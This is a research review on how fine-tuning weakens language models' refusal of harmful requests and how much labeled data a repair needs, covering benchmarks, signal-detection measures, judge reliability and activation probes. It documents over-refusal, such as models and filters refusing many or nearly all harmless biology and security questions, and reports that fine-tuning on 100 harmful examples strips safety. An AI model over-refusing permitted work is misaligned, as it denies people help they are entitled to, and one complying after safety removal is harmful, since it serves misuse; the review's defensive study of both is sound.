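# How much labeled data is needed to restore a refusal boundary without overrefusal

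## The refusal boundary and how further training damages it

Before releasing a large language model as a chat assistant, developers usually train it to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank, and to answer the rest. The refusal boundary is the line between the requests it declines and those it answers. Further training, for instance to improve the model's answers to medical questions, can shift this boundary even if nobody intended it and the new data contained nothing harmful. A damaged model is one that once refused harmful requests reliably but no longer does after further training or some other modification.

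A repair tries to restore the refusals by training the model on labeled examples, which are requests marked harmful or harmless, each paired with the answer the model should learn to give. The number of examples matters because someone has to write or check each one. If the examples teach refusal too broadly, the model may start declining harmless questions that only sound dangerous.

### How a model learns to refuse

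A model that has learned to predict text still needs a later training stage, alignment, to give it a dependable refusal boundary. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety part of alignment as teaching the model to refuse unsafe queries. The basic tool is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect pairs of requests and desired answers, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. One refusal example in *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs a question about hacking into someone's phone with a reply that this is illegal and that the user should respect other people's privacy. A harmless example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer.

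Training on a request x and a written answer y lowers −log P(y|x), which makes the answer more probable. The formula has no term for whether a request is harmful, so that label reaches the model only through the written answer. The model generalizes from these pairs to requests outside the training set. Many developers add a round of preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

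*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its own models, describes training on a mix of general helpfulness data, adversarial requests, and harmless requests that resembled the adversarial ones. Meta's developers tuned the proportions by experiment and found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than its quantity. The model with 8 billion weights needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion version to reach comparable safety, and it was harder to balance. The number of examples that works for one model is therefore a poor guide for a model of a different size.

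Fine-tuning can change every weight, but much of the research on damage and repair uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources. Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + γBA, where A and B are narrow matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank, which is the dimension A and B share, limits how much the add-on can store. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

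*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction sets, provided its add-on covered more than the model's attention layers. Even at rank 1, the add-on for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million trainable parameters, so a repair with a few hundred examples is unlikely to exceed its capacity.

### Requests on either side of the line

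It is easy to classify a request for help robbing a bank as harmful and a request for help with school arithmetic as harmless. Borderline requests are also harmless, but they resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023), a test suite for needless refusals, gives the example of asking how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program. Meta's borderline prompts include one about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

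A model can make two kinds of error. Harmful compliance, or under-refusal, means answering a request it should decline. Many papers report its frequency as the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is a plain question. Over-refusal means declining a request it should answer. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. For example, a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so measuring only harmful compliance shows very little about whether a repair worked.

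The two errors are not necessarily equally serious. Röttger and colleagues point out that over-refusal limits a model's usefulness without obviously causing harm, and they think it reasonable to tolerate some over-refusal in return for a large gain in safety. This trade-off is probably less favorable in a medical or computer-security product, where many legitimate questions are borderline.

People also disagree about where the line belongs. For *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag asked safety experts to check requests that a language model had written and labeled. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often rejected a harmless label because the softened request still seemed harmful to them. Some developers have also stopped treating refusal and compliance as the only two options. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*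 (2025) describes training for OpenAI's GPT-5 that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help, so the model can partly answer a request that an older model would have refused outright. Such a model has to separate safe from unsafe content within an answer, as well as decide which requests to refuse. Most research on damage and repair still counts refusals and compliances, so treating the boundary as a line between requests is adequate for reading it.

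### Two routes to damage

Further training can damage the refusal boundary directly when the data contain harmful requests with compliant answers. An attacker may have put these examples there, or a filter may have missed them. Training on them makes harmful answers more probable, just as earlier training made refusals more probable. Ordinary training on harmless material can also damage the boundary.

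Zhang and colleagues measured both on Llama-3.1-8B, using a set of 330 harmful requests. The original model complied with 1.5% of them. It complied with 18.5% after training on database queries and 95.5% after training on 100 harmful examples. When they mixed the 100 harmful examples into the database queries, compliance reached 96.7%, so the harmless data gave no protection. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports that two other models lost some safety after harmless training and more when the data included harmful samples.

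Training on harmless data damages each model less than training on harmful data, but people do it every day. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are deploying a less safe model.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of this kind of damage. It covers 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless datasets. Refusal weakened in 84 of them, meaning that harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general requests and answers, it began a numbered plan. A version given the same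 amount of training on arithmetic word problems still refused.

That contrast held fairly well across the grid. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points, while word problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. OLMo-2-13B was the exception, losing 23 to 35 points after the word problems. Zhang and colleagues' results fit the pattern less well, since database queries and dialogue summarization are also narrow tasks, and summarization took Llama-3.1-8B to 30.9%. The kind of data predicts damage only loosely, and how the training changes the weights also matters. LoRA on general instruction data left Llama-3.1-8B complying with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, while full fine-tuning left it complying with 54% to 84%.

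Chance also plays a part. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A repair tested on a single damaged model has therefore been tested on only one of the widely varying outcomes that similar training can produce.

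*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on arithmetic or general helpfulness can damage refusal. It starts from evidence that safe behavior depends on a small number of directions in the space of possible weight changes. A random step in n dimensions has only about d/n of its squared length along any fixed set of d directions. With n in the billions, that share is close to zero. Springer and colleagues argue that unrelated training therefore misses the sensitive directions at first, but that the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path of training toward them. Under their assumptions, the drift along these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴.

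Those assumptions are demanding. The basic version requires the original model to fit its alignment data perfectly and the new task to be coupled to the sensitive directions in the right way. The result is also a lower bound for early training, so it does not determine the shape of the whole curve. In the runs where Cao and colleagues tracked weakening refusal, harmful compliance rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps before the damage slowed. Stopping at step 25 would have avoided more than half of the increase, but refusal had already weakened noticeably by then.

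### Installing, preserving and restoring refusal

Research on refusal data mixes three tasks that start from different models. Installing refusal means teaching it to a model that never had it. Preserving refusal means keeping it while the model learns something new. Restoring refusal, or repairing it, means bringing it back after the model has lost it.

Installing a refusal boundary tends to involve thousands of examples. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of training methods, used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,000 harmful English requests, which they varied and translated across 44 languages. They trained the base version of Apertus-8B, an open model, on the resulting data along with harmless counterparts and general instruction data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model complied with 3.3% of harmful test requests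 and refused 13.5% of harmless ones built from the same templates. Preference training lowered those figures to 1.5% and 7.7%, so over-refusal was still the larger error.

Preserving a refusal boundary is easier in one respect than restoring it, because the boundary still exists when the work begins. One common approach mixes safety examples into the new training data, and *Antibody* (2026) lists it among the defenses that act during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues analyze a version that minimizes the loss on the new task plus λ times the loss on safety examples, where λ sets how much safety counts. They prove that the safety loss is smaller when the safety examples resemble the original alignment data, which outside developers often don't have. A second approach limits how far the weights may move from the aligned model. It needs no safety examples, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments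 it also limited learning of the new task. Those experiments used a general instruction dataset as the alignment data, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusal.

Restoring a refusal boundary starts after fine-tuning, with a model whose new skills somebody wants to keep. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, treat this as a separate problem. Given an aligned model and a fine-tuned descendant that refuses less, the task is to make the descendant refuse harmful requests again while keeping its performance on harmless ones the same. They worked on publicly available medical, legal and financial models, like those a developer might download and find to have weakened refusals. Their method edits the weights directly, without further training.

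Surveys such as *SafeTuneBed* (2025) and *Surgery* (2026) sort defenses by whether they act during the original alignment, during the new fine-tuning or after it, but comparisons of results often mix these stages. Zhang and colleagues compare their repair with Vaccine, which hardens a model before fine-tuning, and Lisa, which adds safety data during fine-tuning. On a Llama-2 model trained on database queries, harmful compliance was 14.6% with Vaccine, 12.0% with Lisa and zero after the repair. The comparison is useful to a company choosing a product, but it is weak evidence about how much labeled data is needed, because Vaccine has to work before the new data are known, whereas a repair can respond to damage that has already happened.

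The three tasks may well need different amounts of data. Installing a refusal boundary requires teaching a model which requests to decline and how to decline them. A model that needs repair may retain some of this, since Cao and colleagues could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the internal states of all 138 of their fine-tuned models. If so, a repair needs fewer than the thousands of examples common in installation. The reduction may be larger for refusals than for harmless examples, because a model that readily relearns to refuse still has to learn which requests not to refuse.

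The size of a repair depends on how many refusal examples it takes to bring harmful compliance back down and how many harmless examples it takes to keep over-refusal from rising in the process. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* used 4,000 refusal examples and 16,000 harmless ones to install refusal. Zhang and colleagues report restoring it with one refusal example, chosen from 256 candidates, and no harmless ones. Because that example was selected, the counts mean little without information about which examples were used.

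## Measuring both errors before and after a repair

A model that refuses every request has a harmful-compliance rate of zero, and so does a model so damaged by training that it produces only gibberish. To exclude gibberish, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) count a refusal only if the undamaged model gives the refusal's wording a reasonably high probability (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*). Detecting blanket refusal requires testing the model on harmless requests.

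Both harmful and harmless requests should be tested on the original model as well as the damaged and repaired ones, because the original's refusal boundary may already have been poor. Lee and colleagues dropped Mistral-7B from their study after the unmodified model refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests. Other models start out refusing too much. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) started with a version of Qwen2.5-3B that refused 95.5% of harmful requests and 19.8% of harmless ones. A repair that restored this model's original behavior exactly would leave it refusing about one in five harmless requests.

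### What the test sets contain and miss

*XSTest* has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. The safe prompts come in ten types, including figurative language and words with two meanings. Röttger and colleagues concluded that needless refusals come from oversensitivity to particular words, which their prompts are good at exposing. But the prompts are short and in English, and they have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have trained on them. OKTest adds 300 harmless questions that also contain alarming words.

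OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts. Researchers often use only its hard subset of 1,319 prompts that models tend to refuse. One of these prompts asks how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. The hard subset makes changes in over-refusal easy to see, but its refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary user would experience. Some of its "harmless" labels are probably also debatable, since the experts in Neuwinger and colleagues' study often rejected such labels in another machine-written collection.

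For harmful requests, AdvBench has 520 blunt instructions, many of them near-duplicates. HarmBench has 400 text requests, but a quarter concern copyright, so a model can do badly on it without saying anything dangerous. HEx-PHI has 330 requests spread evenly over 11 categories of prohibited use. Most of these requests are plainly harmful, so they are better for detecting damage than for locating a boundary. XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts are closer to the boundary. OR-Bench also includes 655 harmful prompts.

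An average over any of these sets can hide a cluster of errors. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A developer who repairs a medical model would likewise need harmless medical questions in the test, since no general set contains many of them.

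### Separation and threshold

If a repair raises refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, the model may have become better at telling them apart, or it may just refuse more readily. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these possibilities. It treats the model as if it gave each request a score and refused whenever the score exceeded a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap.

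*Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) defines separation, d′, as the distance between the groups' average scores, measured in units of their spread. The threshold, c, is its position relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the refusal rate on harmful requests and F for the refusal rate on harmless ones,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower c means more refusal of both kinds of request. A model that refuses everything has equal H and F, so its separation is essentially zero.

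The table shows a hypothetical damaged model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and three possible outcomes of repairing it.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0.60 | 0.01 | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| Only the threshold moves | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.58 | −1.04 |
| Blunt repair | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.85 | −0.90 |
| Precise repair | 0.99 | 0.02 | 4.38 | −0.14 |

In all three outcomes, harmful compliance falls from 40% to 1%. The blunt repair achieves this mostly by lowering the threshold, by 1.94, while separation rises by only 0.27. Reaching 1% by lowering the threshold alone would make the model refuse 40% of harmless requests, so the blunt repair's 30% is only a modest improvement.

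The same analysis can be applied to real damage using Heimann and Jacob's results. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic word problems, its refusal rate fell from 95.5% to 81.0% on harmful requests and from 19.8% to 7.3% on harmless ones. Separation fell from 2.54 to 2.33, while the threshold rose from −0.42 to 0.29. Most of the damage was therefore a general drop in refusals, which a developer who measured only over-refusal would have mistaken for an improvement.

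Heimann and Jacob use a simpler measure, J, which is H minus F. They also tried a training method that gives more weight to the final answer of each problem than to the working. At its strongest setting, J was 77.9 points, against 73.7 after ordinary training and 75.7 in the original model. They conclude that the method improved discrimination beyond the original level. The same refusal rates give a d′ of 2.45, which is better than after ordinary training but still below the original 2.54. The results differ because J also depends on the threshold. For any fixed d′, J is highest when c is zero, and this setting happened to bring c to −0.01. A weakness of d′ is that it assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Reporting H and F lets readers calculate either measure.

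Thresholds can also move without any training. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusal rather than answering, and average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Average d′ varied by up to 0.21 between kinds of prompt, nearly as much as c, but the direction differed from model to model. The contrast between c and d′ is less sharp than the title suggests, partly because c has half the sampling error of d′, which makes its shifts easier to detect.

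If a developer changes the system prompt or the form of the input between the "before" and "after" tests, the resulting shift in refusals can easily be mistaken for an effect of the repair. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to text requests. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 40.0% to 74.1% on OR-Bench's hard harmless requests and from 90.1% to 96.8% on the harmful ones. The image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, upward in some and downward in others.

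### How many prompts a test needs

For a refusal rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). An over-refusal rate of 5% on *XSTest*'s 250 safe prompts therefore has a margin of about 2.7 percentage points. OR-Bench's 1,319 hard prompts would reduce the margin to 1.2 points, and a margin of one point would take about 1,800 prompts.

The formula does not work when a test finds no errors. In that case, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A repaired model that complies with none of HEx-PHI's 330 requests could still have a true harmful-compliance rate of 0.9%. Some of Lee and colleagues' comparisons use 50 AdvBench prompts, and a perfect score on 50 rules out only rates above about 6%. Near-duplicates weaken the evidence further, because ten versions of one request provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

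Changes in separation are harder to measure than the rates. In the worked example, the blunt repair raised the separation, d′, by 0.27. With 330 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, that gain would have a margin of error of about 0.65, so it could be due to chance. The threshold fell by 1.94, which would have a margin of error of only about 0.3. A test of this size can show that a repair made a model much more likely to refuse, but not whether the model also became slightly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

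Perfect scores are also a problem, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Zhang, Feng and colleagues use the usual correction, which adds half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. If a model refuses nothing on either set, its corrected F is 0.5/251 on XSTest and 0.5/1,320 on OR-Bench's hard subset. This difference alone makes d′ about 0.5 higher on the larger set. A fair comparison of near-perfect models therefore needs test sets of the same size.

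Testing the same prompts before and after a repair can reveal a change that separate samples would miss. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 250 harmless prompts before the repair and 20 after it. If the two rates came from separate samples, they would be too close to rule out chance. But if the prompts were the same, and the model newly refused nine and newly answered only one, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.02). Testing more prompts doesn't measure the variation between training runs that Cao and colleagues found, so a developer has to repeat the repair to measure it.

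### How scoring goes wrong

Measuring either error requires deciding whether each answer is a refusal. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". This misses refusals that use unexpected words. Röttger and colleagues found that one configuration of Llama 2 declined to explain how to blow up a balloon on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful". The search can also count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then helps.

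Most recent studies use another language model as a judge, and their results depend on whether the judge is used to detect refusals or unsafe answers. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with a refusal-phrase matcher and with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Such answers might have been unusually worded refusals, harmless redirections or attempts too incompetent to be dangerous. The remaining 8%, nearly 800 answers, contained a refusal phrase along with content that Llama-Guard rated unsafe.

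Subtracting the unsafe rate from 100% overstates how often a model refuses. This is a particular problem for d′, which requires refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. A study that reports only unsafe output for harmful requests and refusals for harmless ones doesn't provide the first of these rates.

Partial refusals are hard to score under either question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes a case where the model declined to give a requested injection dose, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. The deliberately strict grading flagged many such answers, including some that discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge could reasonably count the same answers as good harm-reduction advice. Clarifying questions are also hard to score. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that standard evaluations often count them as refusals, although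 a model that asks what the user means may be about to help.

Judge models agree much more about refusal than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas gave the same answers to two judges and found a correlation of 0.990 between their over-refusal rates but only 0.356 between their harmful-compliance rates. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. A human checked 50 answers on which the judges supposedly disagreed, but the results don't show which judge was better. The human reportedly matched one judge 47 times and the other 41 times, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels each time.

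Zhang, Feng and colleagues' two judges gave the same refused-or-answered verdict on 95.3% of 85,927 answers, but the other 4.7% is about as large as the entire over-refusal rate of many models. Changes were more dependable than levels, as the judges' estimates of how far the blank image moved each threshold had a correlation of 0.99. A developer can therefore trust a before-and-after difference from one judge more than either rate alone. This no longer holds if the repair also changes the style of refusal, for example from flat apologies to partial help, since the judge may not treat both styles alike.

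Using the wrong denominator can also distort a rate. Al Hasan and Biswas's *XSTest* rates are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests they divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, the 4.2% over-refusal rate they report for Llama-3-8B should be 7.6%.

### Where models stood in 2026

Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench figures avoid that problem. They cover mostly older open models and, judging by their narrow margins of error, the full set of harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the harmful ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 0.3% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, had high rates of both errors, refusing 40.7% of the harmless prompts and answering 11.7% of the harmful ones unsafely. Qwen2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

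Across the 21 models in the audit, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, but the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.40. The sample is too small to establish Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that the errors are independent. The results for individual models are enough to show that a model with a high refusal rate can be unsafe and one with a low refusal rate can be safe.

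Newer open models still make many errors on OR-Bench's hard subset. The rates below come from Zhang, Feng and colleagues' tests without images, and the last two columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.6% | 81.4% | 1.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 92.7% | 40.9% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.1% | 40.6% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
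| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% | 4.5% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% | 3.6% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Qwen3.8-27B would rank first on harmful requests alone, but it has the lowest separation of the five models. Gemma-3-12B answers nearly a quarter of the harmful requests but is the best at distinguishing them from harmless ones. None of these models had gone through a damaging round of training, so a repaired model that refused 40% of this subset would not be unusual by current standards.

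Developers of the leading closed models report much lower error rates on their own tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 covering requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, those figures rose to 99.5% and 0.34%. The other three Claude models that Anthropic tested both ways also became safer and refused more under that prompt. A "harmless response" can be a safe redirection or a refusal, so d′ can't be calculated directly from these figures. Anthropic announced a successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

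OpenAI has largely moved away from refusal as its measure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's responses and actions stay within policy, on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Because of this selection, the error rates don't describe everyday use. The card reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer legitimate ones. Another OpenAI page, *path to astra*, reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model has become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones or just refuses more readily.

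Independent tests of these closed models are small. Gupta and Tanwisuth included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because of cost they ran only 28 to 30 *XSTest* prompts on each. A model could get all 30 prompts right and still have a true error rate above 9%.

Users may also see refusals that come from separate filters around the model, and Anthropic ran its tests of Claude Fable without those filters. When the first version came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate was much higher in the affected subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce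 false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Retraining the model would not have removed those blocks, so a developer who sees too many refusals in a finished product should test the model without its filters before collecting labeled examples.

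## What a damaged model can still tell apart

When a model starts answering harmful requests, its internal states may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or the distinction may survive but lead to refusal less often. Refusal rates can be the same in both cases, but Cao and colleagues point out that the two need different repairs. Labeled examples have to teach the distinction again if it is gone, but if it survives they only have to reconnect it to refusal, which should take fewer examples.

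### Fitting a probe or a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces an activation, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A token's activation can depend on all the tokens before it, so the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. The chat template adds a few formatting tokens after the request, and the model's answer begins after the last of them.

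A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to these activations. A researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model and records the activation h at one layer and one token position. Logistic regression then finds weights w and an offset b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the harmless ones. A probe with thousands of weights could simply memorize a few hundred requests, so researchers penalize large weights and test the probe on new requests. Cao and colleagues fitted each of their probes on 432 requests of each kind and tested it on another 288 of each.

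Fitting a probe doesn't change the model. It needs only a label for each request, without the written answer that a repair example includes, so each probe example takes less work to produce than a repair example.

A simpler method is to average the activations of the harmful requests, average those of the harmless requests, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A new request's score is how far its activation lies along r. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to find what they called the refusal direction. Using 128 requests of each kind, they computed a candidate r for every layer and every template token after the request. They then chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 requests of each kind.

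The difference of means ignores how activations vary within each group. It is the standard optimal linear classifier only if that variation is the same for both groups and equal in every direction (Llorente-Saguer, 2026, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*). Logistic regression can correct for uneven variation, but it can more easily overfit a small sample.

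### Ranking requests and placing the threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

Turning scores into decisions also requires a threshold. Suppose four harmful requests score 6, 7, 8 and 9, four harmless ones score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 5. If damage to the model lowers every score by 5, the harmful requests still outrank the harmless ones, so the AUROC is still 1. But all eight scores are now below the threshold, so the probe labels everything harmless and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

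This matches the distinction between separation, d′, and the threshold, c, in a model's refusals. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A d′ of 2 therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

A direction with a high AUROC can still misclassify many requests at a useful threshold. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 12 small models using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and reached an average AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless requests, the same directions caught 79.7% of the harmful ones. Difference of means had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. In a product where almost every request is harmless, the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate is more relevant than AUROC.

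### Applying an old probe to a damaged model

Lee and colleagues fitted probes on six undamaged models from four families, then applied them unchanged to damaged versions of the same models. Keeping the probes fixed matters because a probe refitted on a damaged model would show only that the information was still there in some form. They used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset, probed each model at four depths, and repeated the damaging training three times. This gave 72 cases at the highest dose, which was 100 harmful training examples.

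The old probes kept an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995 across those 72 cases, but accuracy at their old thresholds ranged from 50% to 95%. It was at most 60% in 49 of the cases, when guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had moved further.

The AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because the probes had been fitted on the same prompts in the undamaged models. When Lee and colleagues used separate prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts, without any activations, reached 0.813, just below the weakest probe result.

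Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the threshold using only harmless prompts. They kept the probe's weights and set the threshold at the score that 95% of 100 harmless prompts fell below, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. They tested it on the 200 harmful prompts and the other 100 harmless ones, for four of the six models. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Labeling every prompt harmless would have scored 33%.

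Accuracy after recalibration depended heavily on the layer. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 96% to 97% at layer 9 but 63% to 70% at layer 24. On separate prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, recalibration raised average accuracy across the two kinds of prompt from 60.2% to 71.3%. For a version trained on harmless data, whose threshold had not needed correcting, recalibration lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points. Recalibration repaired only the probe, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether it could restore the model's refusals.

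Much of the surviving separability probably doesn't come from safety training. Lee and colleagues fitted new probes on three base models, which had not been aligned. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions.

A damaged model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones isn't enough by itself to let developers restore refusal with few labeled examples. Base models separate these prompts almost as well as aligned models do, yet developers tend to use thousands of examples to install refusal in them. A damaged model may have an advantage over a base model if part of the link between recognizing harm and refusing remains, but a probe for harmfulness doesn't measure that link.

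### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Cao and colleagues' results help locate the damage. They applied fixed probes at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template. At the end of the request, the AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation between the two kinds of request was 97% to 113% of its original size.

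At the end of the template, the models whose refusal had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which had stayed in place. For example, on a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1, training Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions moved the request about robbing a bank from 1.02 to 0.52. Training on arithmetic, which didn't weaken refusal, left it at 1.01.

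The drift closely tracked the models' behavior. Among models with weakened refusal, the harmful requests they answered had a median position of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the answered requests were still at 0.95. The old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the end of the template but at most 3% at the end of the request.

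Some of this change is unrelated to safety, since any fine-tuning alters how a model begins its answers. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for whether a request was unusually long. At the end of the template, this probe kept 72% of its separation in models that still refused and 58% in models that refused less. The harmfulness probe kept 87% and 38% respectively, so it followed refusal more closely. Refitting the harmfulness probe on the damaged models raised its separation to 67%, so part of the information had been rearranged rather than lost.

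Lee and colleagues' old thresholds probably failed so often partly because they applied them to the last token of the whole input, where Cao and colleagues also found the damage. Lee and colleagues' models also had a different kind of damage, because they were trained on harmful examples. In Cao and colleagues' models, no harmless request crossed the old threshold at the end of the template, so there was room to lower it. The AUROC of at least 0.981 suggests that lowering it would have recovered most of the missed harmful requests.

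*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model refused. Some harmless requests that a model refused still grouped with other harmless requests at the end of the request, so a model can over-refuse even when its activations contain the information needed to avoid it.

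To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm. Shifting a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The first result is stronger evidence because "No" also counted as a refusal in this test, as the researchers explained in an online discussion of their work. An unchanged "No" therefore doesn't prove that the model still classed the request as harmless.

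Other measurements also show a difference between recognition and refusal. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction computed over all the words of a request with one computed at the end of the template and found an average angle of 73° between them, where 90° would mean no overlap. Harmful requests remained about as detectable in models whose refusal other people had deliberately removed, with an AUROC within 0.003 of the original models.

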